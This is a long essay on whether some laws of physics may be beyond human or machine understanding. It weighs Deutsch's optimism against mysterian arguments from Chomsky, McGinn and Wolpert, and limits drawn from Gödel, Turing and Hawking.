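In the interview with Cowen, Deutsch says that believing in a barrier to understanding is logically equivalent to believing in the supernatural. He argues that whatever lies past the barrier would still affect people on this side, and that it might as well be the work of Zeus.

The equivalence does not hold. Someone who says that Zeus causes lightning is offering a bad explanation, whereas Rees says only that some things may have a true explanation that people cannot find. Unlike Zeus, a closed law could also affect people in predictable ways. If quantum gravity were closed to humans, its effects at ordinary energies might still amount to a few numbers that physicists could measure and rely on, as engineers rely on g.

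*Book Review* quotes another argument from Deutsch, which he thinks rules out permanent barriers. Every physical transformation, he says, is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. If some permitted transformation could not be achieved whatever anyone knew, that would be a regularity in nature. All regularities have explanations, so this one would follow from a law, and the law would forbid the transformation after all.

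This argument is about what people could do if they had the knowledge, and it does not show that they can get it. It also relies on the premise that every regularity has an explanation, which is a strange thing to say of a fundamental law, since by definition no deeper law explains it. Deutsch can avoid this difficulty because he does not expect a last law. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Horgan asked him about a final theory of physics, and Deutsch guessed that deeper theories will always reveal still deeper problems. On this view, people can reach each law in turn, but there may be no fundamental laws.

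Deutsch is more convincing when he says that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. Mathematicians proved that some problems are undecidable; they did not just say that it would be arrogant to expect to solve everything. He adds that even if the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, they would still be comprehensible. Physicists could call the function f(x) and study its properties, and would lose only the ability to calculate some of its values. He admits that his view is philosophical and that no experiment could refute it.

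### Horgan's objections and finite memory

The science journalist John Horgan called Deutsch's hope delusional in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* He thought Rees's view was more scientific, because natural selection shaped people to reproduce rather than to understand black holes. Deutsch usually answers such objections by saying that people can supplement their brains with pencils, paper and computers.

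Horgan also argued that physics has already run into cognitive limits. Physicists accept quantum mechanics because it works, he wrote, but most cannot make sense of it. Deutsch thinks it makes perfect sense on the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some universe. Horgan asked whether something hardly any other physicist finds compelling is really an explanation. Popularity is a poor test, since few astronomers in 1550 thought that the Earth moved. But physicists who know the theory equally well still disagree about what it describes, so it is hard for any of them to be sure they have understood it. Barnum (2012), reviewing Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* in Physics Today, adds that Deutsch is more confident about the many worlds than he should be, given his own view that even our best theories may be false.

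In Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?*, Horgan accuses Deutsch of contradicting himself by wanting science to solve the deepest mysteries and also never run out of them. The two wishes are compatible, because people could eventually solve every problem even if new ones kept appearing, just as someone who counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever will reach every whole number and never finish. But Horgan is right to call Deutsch's view a radical claim about nature, as nobody has evidence that the layers of physical law go on forever.

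A different objection is that people have finite memories, while a universal machine needs as much memory as its program demands. One commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* argues that a limit on memory also limits which theories a mind can entertain, so a difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind. Another replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it, which is also Deutsch's position. Patel raised the possibility that in an expanding universe, only a finite amount of matter is ever within reach. Finite matter can do only a finite amount of computing. Deutsch answered that theories of cosmology change about once a decade, that he guesses there is no such limit, and that any limit would come from the universe and not from human hardware.

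That is a good defense of the equality of people and machines, because a finite universe would limit both, but it doesn't support the claim that people can understand every law. If the shortest explanation of some law needed more memory than the universe could hold, nobody would ever understand it, though no known law needs an explanation nearly that long.

Using outside memory also makes it less clear who does the understanding. Another commenter compares a person who relies on pencil and paper to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who follows written instructions to give correct answers in Chinese without understanding the answers. The comparison is fair to someone who only follows steps, but less fair to a physicist who writes down a long calculation so she can go back over it, find the important part and think about that.

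### Tools that extend the mind

Boudry and colleagues' argument does not depend on people being universal explainers. They note that instruments turn ultraviolet light and gravitational waves, which nobody can sense directly, into something people can perceive. Other tools extend thought. Writing gives people more memory, and computers let them model the climate, which no unaided brain could do. Scientists also draw on what colleagues and predecessors have worked out. People can combine all these aids, and nobody can say in advance which tools they will invent next.

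Boudry and colleagues argue that such a species is easy to underestimate. They imagine alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago, notice that humans evolved among slow objects in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics. The visitors are wrong, even though human brains have hardly changed since. This is a good answer to anyone who infers the limits of human science from the human brain alone. But the example uses two theories that people did find, and nobody can list the theories that people will never find. The visitors would also have been right so far if they had concluded the same about chimpanzees.

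Quantum mechanics is the main test case, because it is so far from everyday experience. Suppose that a photon can reach a detector by two routes, and that with only one route open it arrives a quarter of the time. Each route has an amplitude, a number whose size squared gives the probability, so each amplitude here has size 1/2. When both routes are open, physicists add the amplitudes before they square. If both are +1/2, they add up to 1 and the photon always arrives. If one is +1/2 and the other −1/2, they cancel, so opening the second route stops the photon from ever arriving. Common sense suggests that it would arrive half the time in either case. In general, amplitudes are complex numbers, which makes them even harder to picture.

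Physicists get some intuition for this from ordinary waves, which also reinforce and cancel one another. Most of what seems strange about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, for example, is also true of sound. A short burst of sound has no exact pitch, and for waves of every kind Δx × Δk ≥ 1/2, where Δx is the spread of the wave in space and Δk is the spread of its wavenumber, which is 2π divided by the wavelength. In quantum mechanics, a particle also has a momentum p = ħk, where ħ is a constant of nature. Multiplying the rule for waves by ħ gives Heisenberg's principle, Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2.

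Physicists can also write quantum theory in different ways, and each version suggests different pictures. In the usual version, a quantum state is a vector in an abstract space. In another, which gives the same predictions, a state is a Wigner function, which resembles a table of probabilities for position and momentum except that some entries can be negative. One analogy can support another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system. The solar system had once seemed bizarre too, and Newton had made it easier to imagine by describing a cannonball fired from a mountaintop.

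The case supports the view that people can keep improving their imaginative understanding, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can find every law. Physicists had to adopt quantum mechanics because of experiments they could do in ordinary laboratories, and the theory turned out to resemble the physics of waves, which they already knew. They may not have these advantages with the next theory.

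### Who has to prove what

Boudry and colleagues argue that, because these tools are so varied, anyone who claims a problem is closed to humans should show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring people any closer to solving it. To show this for consciousness, McGinn would have to know a great deal about consciousness, about the human mind and about why the mind cannot understand consciousness. If consciousness is as closed as he says, it is hard to see how he could know all that.

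People can sometimes prove that something can't be done. Greek geometers looked for a way to divide any angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked straightedge. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists. But his proof covers only those tools. Someone who makes two marks on the straightedge can trisect any angle, by a method that goes back to Archimedes.

The example helps both sides, because it shows that a claim of impossibility can rest on more than a feeling, and that a small addition to the tools can get around it. But nobody can list every tool that people might ever invent, so Boudry and colleagues could keep making their demand even if humans really could not grasp some law. A pessimist would need a proof that covered all possible tools, as Turing's proof about undecidable problems covers all possible algorithms, and nobody has such a proof about the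 human mind and the laws of physics.

So it is fair to put the burden of proof on McGinn, who says "never", but not on Rees, who says only that some aspects of reality could be beyond human brains. An optimist who says that people can grasp every law makes as sweeping a claim as McGinn's and owes an argument too. Boudry and colleagues accept this, since they concede that people may never fully represent some areas of reality. Their argument makes it reasonable to keep trying but does not establish that trying will succeed.

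Deutsch's argument, if it worked, would establish more than Boudry and colleagues' argument does. The two are more similar than they seem, because Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines and humans like universal computers. But they offer this only as a possibility, and their case for tools doesn't depend on it.

### The quantum gravity test

In September 2025 Deutsch agreed to a test that would change his mind about language models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was at the Berlin headquarters of the publisher Axel Springer to collect an award. According to Telecomlive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*, Altman's host asked about his favorite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him by bringing in Deutsch live from Oxford.

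Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* quotes Altman asking Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, had figured out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, including which problems it was thinking about and why it had chosen to work on that one. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that when asked whether this would be enough to show general intelligence, Deutsch said, "I think it would, yes."

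For Deutsch, the story behind a theory matters at least as much as the theory itself. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes him as saying that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations. He also holds that science begins when someone sees a problem, so in his view solving problems that other people have set is not enough. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 percent of a set of unpublished research problems, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. The result is remarkable, but physicists had chosen the problems and already knew the answers.

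Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity without being good at much else. The objection has some force if the model only has to produce a theory. It is weaker against the whole test, because choosing a deep problem, solving it and explaining those choices would require a wide range of abilities.

Knowing whether the model had succeeded would be a harder problem. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that physicists already have sophisticated candidates, such as string theory, but lack the experimental evidence to choose among them. An AI could add a better candidate, but it would still have to agree with data that nobody has collected yet. General relativity passed a test of this kind in 1919, when astronomers watching a solar eclipse found that the Sun bends starlight about twice as much as a Newtonian estimate predicts.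 If nobody can do a comparable experiment for quantum gravity, GPT-8 could have the right theory and the judges would be unable to tell.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that avoids this difficulty because the judges would already know the answer. According to The News International's *New AGI benchmark*, he would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. But people could get the evidence for general relativity, so passing the test would be little evidence that a system could find laws for which people can't get the evidence.

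Altman's version of the test also assumes that people could follow the model's account of its discovery. Deutsch thinks they always could, given enough time and help. But if machines can grasp some laws that humans cannot, a model might discover quantum gravity and honestly explain how it did so, yet no physicist could understand the explanation. The model would then fail the test because of human limits rather than any lack of intelligence.

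## The view that some laws are closed to humans but perhaps open to machines

Several philosophers and scientists argue that a brain shaped by evolution probably cannot grasp everything about nature. Machines have a different origin, so they might grasp some of what people cannot, including laws that no physicist could follow.

### Problems and mysteries

The linguist Noam Chomsky divides questions into problems, which a creature's mind can solve, and mysteries, which it cannot. Like cognitive closure, this division depends on the species. *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (Chomsky, 2014) gives the example of a rat, which no amount of training will get through a maze whose correct route depends on prime numbers, because rats lack the concept of a prime. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments.

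Chomsky thinks such limits follow from ordinary biology. The genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings. In his lecture *What Can We Understand?* (2014), he applies the same reasoning to thought. People can form good theories from limited evidence because their minds consider only a narrow range of hypotheses, but that range may leave out the right hypothesis, or even the right question.

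Chomsky also answers Deutsch's claim that progress has no bounds. He points out that an infinite range can still have limits, since English contains infinitely many sentences and none of them is Greek. This is correct, but people can say in English most of what they say in Greek. The philosopher Michael Vlerick uses languages to make roughly this point in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (2017). He argues that biology restricts how people can represent the world, but that this doesn't imply that some part of the world is beyond them. An alien physicist might have a theory of gravity that no human could read, while humans had their own theory of gravity.

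One of Vlerick's own examples suggests that a translation may not always exist. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke found that people have two innate number systems, one that is exact up to about three and one that roughly compares larger quantities. Vlerick says that without them people would probably never have developed mathematics, which would have put most of modern science out of reach. It is hard to see how people who could not count would have arrived at general relativity by another route. Humans may lack another ability that is just as important, though nobody has shown this.

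Chomsky's main example from physics is gravity. Galileo and his successors considered a theory intelligible only if a craftsman could in principle build a machine that worked the same way, with parts that push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space without contact, and Newton himself called that idea "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. According to Chomsky, scientists never solved this mystery and instead gave up on making the world intelligible, settling for intelligible theories about it.

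SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *The mechanical philosophy and mysterianism* (2020) objects that the obstacle was temporary. In general relativity, changes in the curvature of space-time spread at the speed of light, so nothing acts at a distance. Galileo might still not have been satisfied, because no craftsman can build a model of curved space-time out of gears. Either way, Newton's contemporaries had representational access to gravity without imaginative understanding, so the episode is not evidence that people cannot find the deepest laws.

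### McGinn on elements and rules

McGinn adopted Chomsky's distinction and tried to explain what puts some questions out of human reach. In *Problems in Philosophy* (1993) he imagines creatures who cannot conceive of a gap inside an object. They can see that some objects can be compressed, but they can never explain why, because the explanation involves empty space between atoms. Elementary physics would seem to them a deep philosophical puzzle. They could still discover an effective theory, such as that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, and build pumps that relied on it, but they would be closed to the deeper theory that explains it.

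McGinn conjectures that humans understand things only as elements combined by lawlike rules. He calls this CALM, for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". In geometry, people build figures out of lines and planes, and in grammar they build sentences out of words. In physics, they describe how pieces of matter are arranged in space and which laws turn one arrangement into the next. McGinn suspects that consciousness is not an arrangement of this kind of the brain's parts, and that humans therefore cannot understand how a brain produces it. He thinks the same may be true of the self, free will and meaning.

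McGinn's conjecture is about philosophy. He counts even the most counterintuitive theories of modern physics as open to people, as Vlerick and Boudry (2017) point out in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. Someone could still adapt his idea to argue that a fundamental law might not consist of elements and rules, and would then be closed to people.

Quantum mechanics makes this adaptation less convincing. Two entangled photons can be in a joint state where they always give the same result at polarizing filters set to the same angle, even though neither has a definite polarization of its own. The pair's state is not a combination of separate states of each photon. Yet physicists have an excellent theory of such pairs. Either CALM is loose enough to include entanglement, in which case it is hard to say what kind of physical law it would exclude, or people have already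 found a law that does not fit it.

McGinn's case also relies on the idea that the mind is a set of specialized parts, and that there may be problems none of them can handle. The philosopher Diana Pérez finds his arguments from this idea inconclusive. McGinn himself allows that one part can sometimes do another's work. For example, people who met a language that their innate language ability couldn't handle might still learn it slowly by forming theories about it, as a scientist would.

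McGinn has since become more doubtful about physics. *Mysterianism Revisited* (McGinn, 2014) lists, among other propositions, that perhaps "nothing in nature is fully intelligible to us". The word "fully" matters because people can use a law they understand only in part.

### The cost of a brain

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *How the Mind Works* (1997) that natural selection shaped the mind to solve problems that mattered to our ancestors' survival and reproduction. Selection does not favor abilities that help with neither. Pinker used this argument mainly to explain why consciousness and free will baffle people so much.

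In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022, revised 2024), the physicist David Wolpert applies similar reasoning to science as a whole. The human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest. High abstract intelligence has also been very rare in the history of life, and Wolpert thinks the simplest explanation is that its drawbacks usually outweigh its benefits. He therefore expects humans to have little more of it than they needed to live as social omnivores on the African savanna.

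Suppose a complete science requires some ability that did not help our ancestors survive and was not a side effect of one that did. Natural selection would not have preserved that ability, so people would lack it and their science would remain incomplete.

Brains use a lot of energy, so we should expect humans to have few abilities that were useless on the savanna. But nobody knows how much physics people can do with the useful ones, or whether a complete science requires any others. People can do quantum mechanics, which didn't help their ancestors survive, so that ability must have come along with others that were useful. Wolpert raises this possibility himself, using the biologists' term "spandrel" for a by-product of evolution.

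Wolpert accepts that tools and culture have greatly enlarged what people can do, but he doubts that they have added any wholly new kind of ability. Early accidents in the evolution of a species restrict what it can later become, and he suspects that the abilities people had when they began doing science may restrict science in the same way. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot form the idea of a question. Wolpert asks whether understanding physical reality requires equally basic ideas that humans cannot form. This is a real possibility, but he gives no way to tell a new kind of ability from an extension of an old one, and algebra could be counted as either.

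### Billions of species that cannot do physics

Wolpert also makes a statistical argument. He argues that every other species that has ever lived lacks the abilities needed to understand physical reality fully, because human science already contains things that no member of those species can understand. Only the human case is unknown. He then uses an "admittedly crude" argument along the lines of Laplace's rule of succession to conclude that humans are overwhelmingly likely to lack these abilities too.

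The rule works as follows. Let p be the unknown proportion of species that lack full understanding, and suppose that before looking at any of them, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability that n species in a row all lack it is pⁿ. If all n do, the probability that the next one does too is

∫pⁿ⁺¹dp / ∫pⁿdp = (n + 1)/(n + 2),

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For n = 1 this is 2/3, and for n = 8 it is 9/10. For a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion.

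The same calculation gives humans about a one in a billion chance of being able to do calculus, since none of the other billion species can. The rule fails here because it treats humans as one more species drawn at random, about which nothing else is known. A great deal is known about humans, including that they can understand human science, which is the test Wolpert uses to mark the other species down.

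Hundreds of thousands of beetle species inherited similar brains from a common ancestor, so together they are closer to one independent observation than to hundreds of thousands.

The probability depends almost entirely on which species one counts in the reference class, and no choice is clearly correct. If the class includes only other species that do science, then n = 0 and the probability is 1/2, which is just the starting assumption. If it consists of ten extinct relatives of modern humans, the probability is 11/12.

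A better argument in the same spirit doesn't depend on the rule. Humans are, as far as anyone knows, the first species on Earth to do science, and they started very recently. It would be a surprising coincidence if the first species able to begin science had exactly enough ability to finish it. It might have much more than enough, though, if Deutsch is right that the ability to explain things comes in a single jump. Wolpert is also asking about a full understanding of physical reality, which is much more than knowing its fundamental laws.

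### Rescher's intelligible world

Rescher's argument also starts from evolution but supports the opposite conclusion. If intelligence takes a lot of energy, it benefits a creature only when the world contains patterns that the creature can learn and use. Without such patterns, natural selection would eliminate large brains. Intelligent creatures do exist, so they must live in a world that is at least partly intelligible to them.

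This argument is persuasive about everyday life. A hunter has to predict how stones fly, where animals go and what other people will do, all of which involve effective theories of things between about a millimeter and a few kilometers in size. But if two worlds were identical at those scales and had different laws at the Planck scale, the same hunters would evolve in both, with the same brains. So evolution cannot have fitted those brains to one set of laws rather than the other.

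The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had claimed that natural selection gave people an instinct for choosing true hypotheses, which is a stronger claim than Rescher's argument requires. Chomsky calls Peirce's claim "completely unsustainable" because he thinks every ability evolution produces has limits.

People have nevertheless studied scales far beyond those on which they evolved. Particle colliders probe distances of about 10⁻¹⁹ meters, 16 powers of ten below a millimeter, and the Planck scale is roughly another 16 powers of ten smaller. Success over the first half of that range is encouraging about the second half, but that success did not follow from Rescher's argument. It depended on the small-scale laws being ones people could find.

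Rescher did not think all intelligent creatures would understand the world in the same way. Vlerick reports that Rescher saw no reason why minds should adapt more uniformly than behavior does, and expected the science of a remote civilization to be very different from ours. If he was right, some theories could be understandable only to some minds, even in an intelligible world.

### Why machines might escape

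Wolpert puts human working memory at about seven items, a limit that machines do not share. Programs can search for patterns in data with hundreds of dimensions, while people can picture only two or three. Human brains had to run on the food our ancestors could find, but a data center can use as much electricity as its owners are willing to buy. Engineers can also abandon a design and start again, which evolution cannot do.

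Wolpert expects that within 50 to 100 years people will breed or build successors with abilities far beyond ours. He suggests asking them whether there are parts of reality that humans cannot conceive. People could understand the answer "yes" even if they couldn't understand anything more about those parts, but they would have to trust the answer because they couldn't check it.

Chomsky's reasoning, like Fodor's, also applies to machines, but a machine would only need different blind spots from ours to grasp a law that is closed to humans. *Chomsky's Problem/Mystery Distinction* (2021) discusses his suggestion that scientists converge on the same theories partly because they share an innate faculty for forming them, since the data alone do not seem enough to explain their agreement. If that is right, a machine without the faculty might arrive at theories that no human would have considered,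 though some of them would presumably be worse than ours.

Machines also share some of the limits of our senses. Vlerick describes scientific instruments as extensions of the senses people already have, because scientists look for things they have some reason to suspect exist. An AI that studies collisions at the Large Hadron Collider receives only the measurements that physicists decided to make, and the detectors discard all but a tiny fraction of the collisions according to criteria people chose. If the evidence for a new law were in the discarded data, a more capable AI would miss it too. Machines can avoid this limit only if they help decide what to measure.

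### Schwartz on understanding without translation

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz argues that people should not expect to understand what machines understand. His main example is the top quark, a heavy particle that decays almost at once into a spray of lighter ones. Physicists traditionally recognize it by looking for signs of a W boson, a particle produced partway through the decay. A neural network trained on simulated collisions does significantly better without being given any information about W bosons.

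Researchers can then search the network for simple quantities that explain its success. They find some, but the network always does better than those quantities alone. Schwartz thinks this extra performance is what makes the network powerful, and he expects the gap to grow.

Schwartz suggests that even the most prized ideas in physics may be aids for limited minds. Electromagnetic fields behave the same way whether or not anyone knows about the symmetries of relativity. Symmetries matter to physicists because they make the laws easier to break into pieces and master, and good notation helps for the same reason. A machine might need neither and might rely instead on more powerful concepts that people can never understand. Mario Krenn and colleagues hold that a machine that understands something should be able to pass it on to a person, but Schwartz replies that nobody expects a person to teach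 calculus to a cat.

The top-quark network is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because physicists had written the Standard Model into the simulations, so there was no unknown law to find. The network learned to weigh many small clues at once, much as people recognize a face without being able to say how. This shows that a skill can be hard to put into human terms, but a fundamental law could be much simpler than the skill of recognizing its effects. Even if people could not understand a law in the machine's terms, they might be able to state it in their own, as Vlerick's comparison with languages suggests.

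Schwartz also compares language models with brains by size. He estimates that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections and a cat's about 10 trillion, while Google's language model PaLM had 540 billion adjustable numbers. Based on their rate of growth, he expected such models to pass the human brain within a few years and far exceed it by the end of the decade. But these counts are a poor guide to what a mind can grasp. PaLM was well below a cat by this measure, yet a version of it could answer many college-level science questions. A machine far above humans on the same scale would not necessarily have concepts that humans could not grasp.

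The comparison with the cat works only if future machines will differ from people as people differ from cats. Deutsch would deny that they will, since people, unlike cats, can explain things. Experiments can help with this question, which biology does not settle, and researchers have already begun testing whether chess grandmasters can learn concepts from a machine.

### Learning from human text

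Language models get much of their knowledge by learning to predict text that people wrote. That text contains only ideas people have already had, so the models may share some of our limits. Minerva, the version of PaLM that answered science questions, was trained on web pages that explained science. Schwartz asks whether generalizing from such examples is so different from what students do. But a student who learns only from human teachers acquires their concepts and probably some of their mistakes.

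Wolpert's essay implies that language models could inherit a basic limit from human language. All human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols, as does human language. Wolpert suspects that this has more to do with how people communicate than with how the world is. Language models also read and write finite strings of symbols, so if some law could not be put in that form, they would be no more able to state it than we are.

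Human text can contain more than its authors understood, however. In the late 16th century the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars for years without knowing that its orbit was an ellipse. Johannes Kepler found the ellipse in those records after Tycho died. A model that learned to predict Tycho's numbers accurately enough would have to capture something about the orbit that he never knew, so predicting text can require more than copying its authors' ideas. But a model can predict most text well without discovering anything new, so training on text gives it only a weak push toward unknown laws.

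Later training can take a model further beyond human examples. Schwartz points to the Go program AlphaGo as a machine that taught itself, and expects that science models could produce their own training data too. The original AlphaGo began by studying games between human experts, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from the rules alone and learned by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, so in Go, at least, human examples did not limit how well a machine could play.

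Go is an unusually favorable case because the rules determine who has won. Mathematics is similar in that a program can check a formal proof even if no person understands the idea behind it. In physics, ideas must ultimately be tested by experiment, and no amount of practice can replace that.

If human experts do the judging instead, training can bring the human limits back. The experts would probably give a low mark to a correct theory they could not follow, so the model would learn to propose theories that physicists find sensible. Training would then discourage the model from suggesting a law that was closed to humans.

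The starting point also matters, because this kind of training strengthens successful attempts that the model already makes. If the model had a one in a trillion chance of finding an idea on each attempt, it would have only about a one in a million chance of being rewarded for that idea even once in a million attempts. Partial credit reduces this problem. If each step toward the idea improves the model's results, training can lead it far from anything in the original text, much as evolution produced eyes through a series of useful stages.

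Engineers can also train a network only on measurements or simulations, with no human text, as they did for the top quark. Such a network has no human concepts to unlearn, though people still choose its training data.

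## The view that some truths of physics are closed to every finite mind

A machine could escape the limits that evolution put on the human brain and still face limits that apply to every finite mind. Fodor gives the most general one, which is that a mind needs some structure of its own to think at all, and any structure rules out some thoughts.

Counting leads to a similar conclusion. A mind that stores n bits has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so it can have at most 2ⁿ different thoughts. There are infinitely many thoughts of the form "1 is a number", "2 is a number" and so on, so infinitely many of them are beyond any finite mind. Fodor was therefore very probably right, but his conclusion matters to physics only if the missing thoughts include some truth of physics. They may not. A mind with only 300 bits would have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and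 physicists can print the equations of the Standard Model on a single page. Logicians have described more exactly what is out of reach.

### What Gödel and Turing proved

A formal system is a list of axioms together with mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. In his first incompleteness theorem, Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if such a system includes basic arithmetic, never leads to a contradiction, and has proofs that a computer could check, then some true statement about whole numbers has no proof in that system.

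Hawking (2002), in *Godel and the End of Physics*, explains the proof in three steps. Gödel first gave every formula its own number. In one simple scheme, the symbol 0 has the code 1 and = has the code 2, and the codes become the exponents of successive prime numbers. The formula 0 = 0 then has the number 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Since 90 splits into primes in only one way, anyone can get the formula back from the number.

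A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it has a number too. "A is a proof of B" then becomes a relationship between two numbers that a computer can check, just as it can check whether one number divides another. Arithmetic can therefore express claims about what the system can prove.

Gödel used this to construct a statement G that amounts to "G has no proof in this system". If G had a proof, the system would contradict itself. So if the system is consistent, G has no proof and is therefore true.

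Mathematicians can add G to the system as a new axiom, but the larger system will then have its own unprovable statement, and so on forever. Luminet (2008), in *Is Science Nearing Its Limits?*, concludes that the theorem sets only "a moving limit". The logician Rachael Alvir, interviewed by Wolchover (2026) in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, says Gödel thought that every well-posed mathematical question might have an answer somewhere in an endless series of stronger systems.

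Turing proved a related result about computers in 1936. Some programs finish and others run forever, and the halting problem is to work out which will happen. Suppose a program H could do this correctly for any program and any input. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes a program P as its input and uses H to find out whether P would halt if given its own text. If H outputs "yes", D loops forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops. When D is given its own text, H's output is about D itself, and D does the opposite. H is therefore wrong about D, so no program can solve the halting problem for every program and input.

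Turing showed only that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. This does not imply that any particular program's behavior is unknowable. For example, anyone can see that a program that prints one word and stops will halt.

A superintelligence would probably face the same limit. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that no machine can compute anything that a universal computer cannot. As far as anyone knows, everything in nature obeys quantum mechanics. A quantum computer could simulate any quantum system, and an ordinary computer could simulate the quantum computer, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. A machine that exploited exotic physics would therefore be faster but still could not solve the halting problem. Fox's argument depends on the currently known laws of physics, and an undiscovered law might let a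 machine compute more, as Penrose suspects. Nobody can be certain that logic limits every possible machine in this way without already knowing a good deal about the fundamental laws.

### Hawking's change of mind

In 1980 Stephen Hawking suggested that theoretical physics might reach its goal by the end of the century. By 2002 he doubted that it ever would, partly because of Gödel's theorem.

Hawking treated a physical theory as a mathematical model, so a mathematical statement that nobody can prove might correspond to a physical question that nobody can answer. He gave the example of dividing wooden blocks into two piles, neither of which can form a rectangle with more than one row. Someone with 28 blocks can do this with piles of 11 and 17, because both numbers are prime. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number of blocks above 2 can be divided this way. If it were true but unprovable,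 nobody could be sure that the next, larger set would also divide this way. Hawking did not give this example much weight, since anyone can check a given set by trying every division.

He was more impressed by the fact that physicists live inside the world they describe. "We are not angels, who view the universe from the outside," he said. A theory of the universe also applies to the people and computers that hold it, so it refers to itself, as G does. He therefore expected it to be either inconsistent or incomplete. He added that physics limits how much information a region can hold. Storing information takes particles, which have energy, so a region packed with too much information collapses into a black hole. The maximum depends on the area of the region's boundary.

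Hawking's points make it very doubtful that anyone inside the universe could have a perfectly detailed description of all of it. But a law is much smaller than such a description. By Hawking's limit, a sphere with a radius of one meter can hold about 10⁷⁰ bits, while a theory that filled a million pages would take up fewer than 10¹¹. Self-reference is also usually harmless. A dictionary can define the word "dictionary" without contradicting itself, and Gödel's result required a very particular kind of self-reference.

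Hawking also set a high standard by defining a complete form of the laws as rules that would, in principle, let people predict the future as accurately as they liked. Physicists could know every fundamental law without meeting that standard.

Hawking's doubts also came from string theory. String theorists have several theories that each work under some conditions and fail under others, and they suspect that all of them belong to one larger structure, M-theory. No one has found a single formulation that works everywhere, and Hawking wondered whether a finite one exists. If none does, no finite mind could state the whole law. This is a reasonable worry about M-theory, but Gödel's theorem does not support it, because the theorem also applies to systems with very few axioms.

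*Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) rejects any use of Gödel against physics, arguing that physicists who need a statement their axioms cannot prove can choose other axioms that do prove it. This is logically correct, but the new axioms would also have to be true of the world, and physicists might have no experiment to test whether they are.

### Machines inside the universe

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) turned a thought similar to Hawking's into a theorem. He noticed that in observing, predicting and remembering, someone sets up a device, poses a question about the universe, and gets an answer. He proved that for any such device in the universe there are questions it cannot answer correctly, whatever the laws of physics are and however much computing power it has.

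The proof uses a version of the liar's paradox. Suppose a device has to answer the question "Will your answer to this question be no?" with yes or no. Yes is wrong because the device did not answer no, and no is wrong because it did. A device given every law and the position of every particle would still answer incorrectly.

Wolpert also defined a strong inference device, which resembles a universal computer. He proved that no universe can contain more than one, so two superintelligences could not both be such a device.

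In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the physicist Philippe Binder suggests that physicists can hope for nothing better than a "theory of almost everything". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies that it "always seemed pretty obvious" that being part of the universe limits what one can predict about it. Aaronson's reaction fits the proof better, because the question that defeats the device is about the device's own answer. If a lamp is wired to come on exactly when a computer predicts that it will stay dark, the computer can never predict the lamp correctly, even if it has all the relevant laws of physics. A bystander who has the same laws and has studied the computer's program may have no trouble.

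In his essay on what people cannot imagine, Wolpert draws a more sweeping conclusion from Gödel and Turing. An oracle, an imaginary box that instantly solves the halting problem for every ordinary program, would let a computer do something no ordinary computer can. But Turing's proof also applies to programs that use the oracle, so this computer cannot solve the halting problem for them. That would take a stronger oracle with the same limitation, and so on without end. Formal systems form a similar series, in which each proves something the one below it cannot. Wolpert imagines aliens at the higher levels running simulations of the civilizations below. He argues that however much people improved their minds, there would be stronger minds above them, and people would never fully grasp physical reality.

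The levels exist as mathematics, but nobody has shown that any mind could occupy the higher ones. If Fox is right about physics, we and every machine anyone can build are on the lowest level. Aliens with ordinary computers could simulate us very quickly and still be unable to solve the halting problem. Even if some beings had oracles, they might need them only for questions about the consequences of the laws, while the laws themselves were simple enough for everyone to understand.

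### A theory of everything and its critics

Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss, Arshid Shabir and Francesco Marino apply these theorems to fundamental physics in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025). They treat the future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system. Its axioms would describe the Planck scale, and an algorithm would derive everything else from them, including space and time. They assume that the list of axioms is finite and consistent and that the theory can express arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, the theory then cannot prove some truths.

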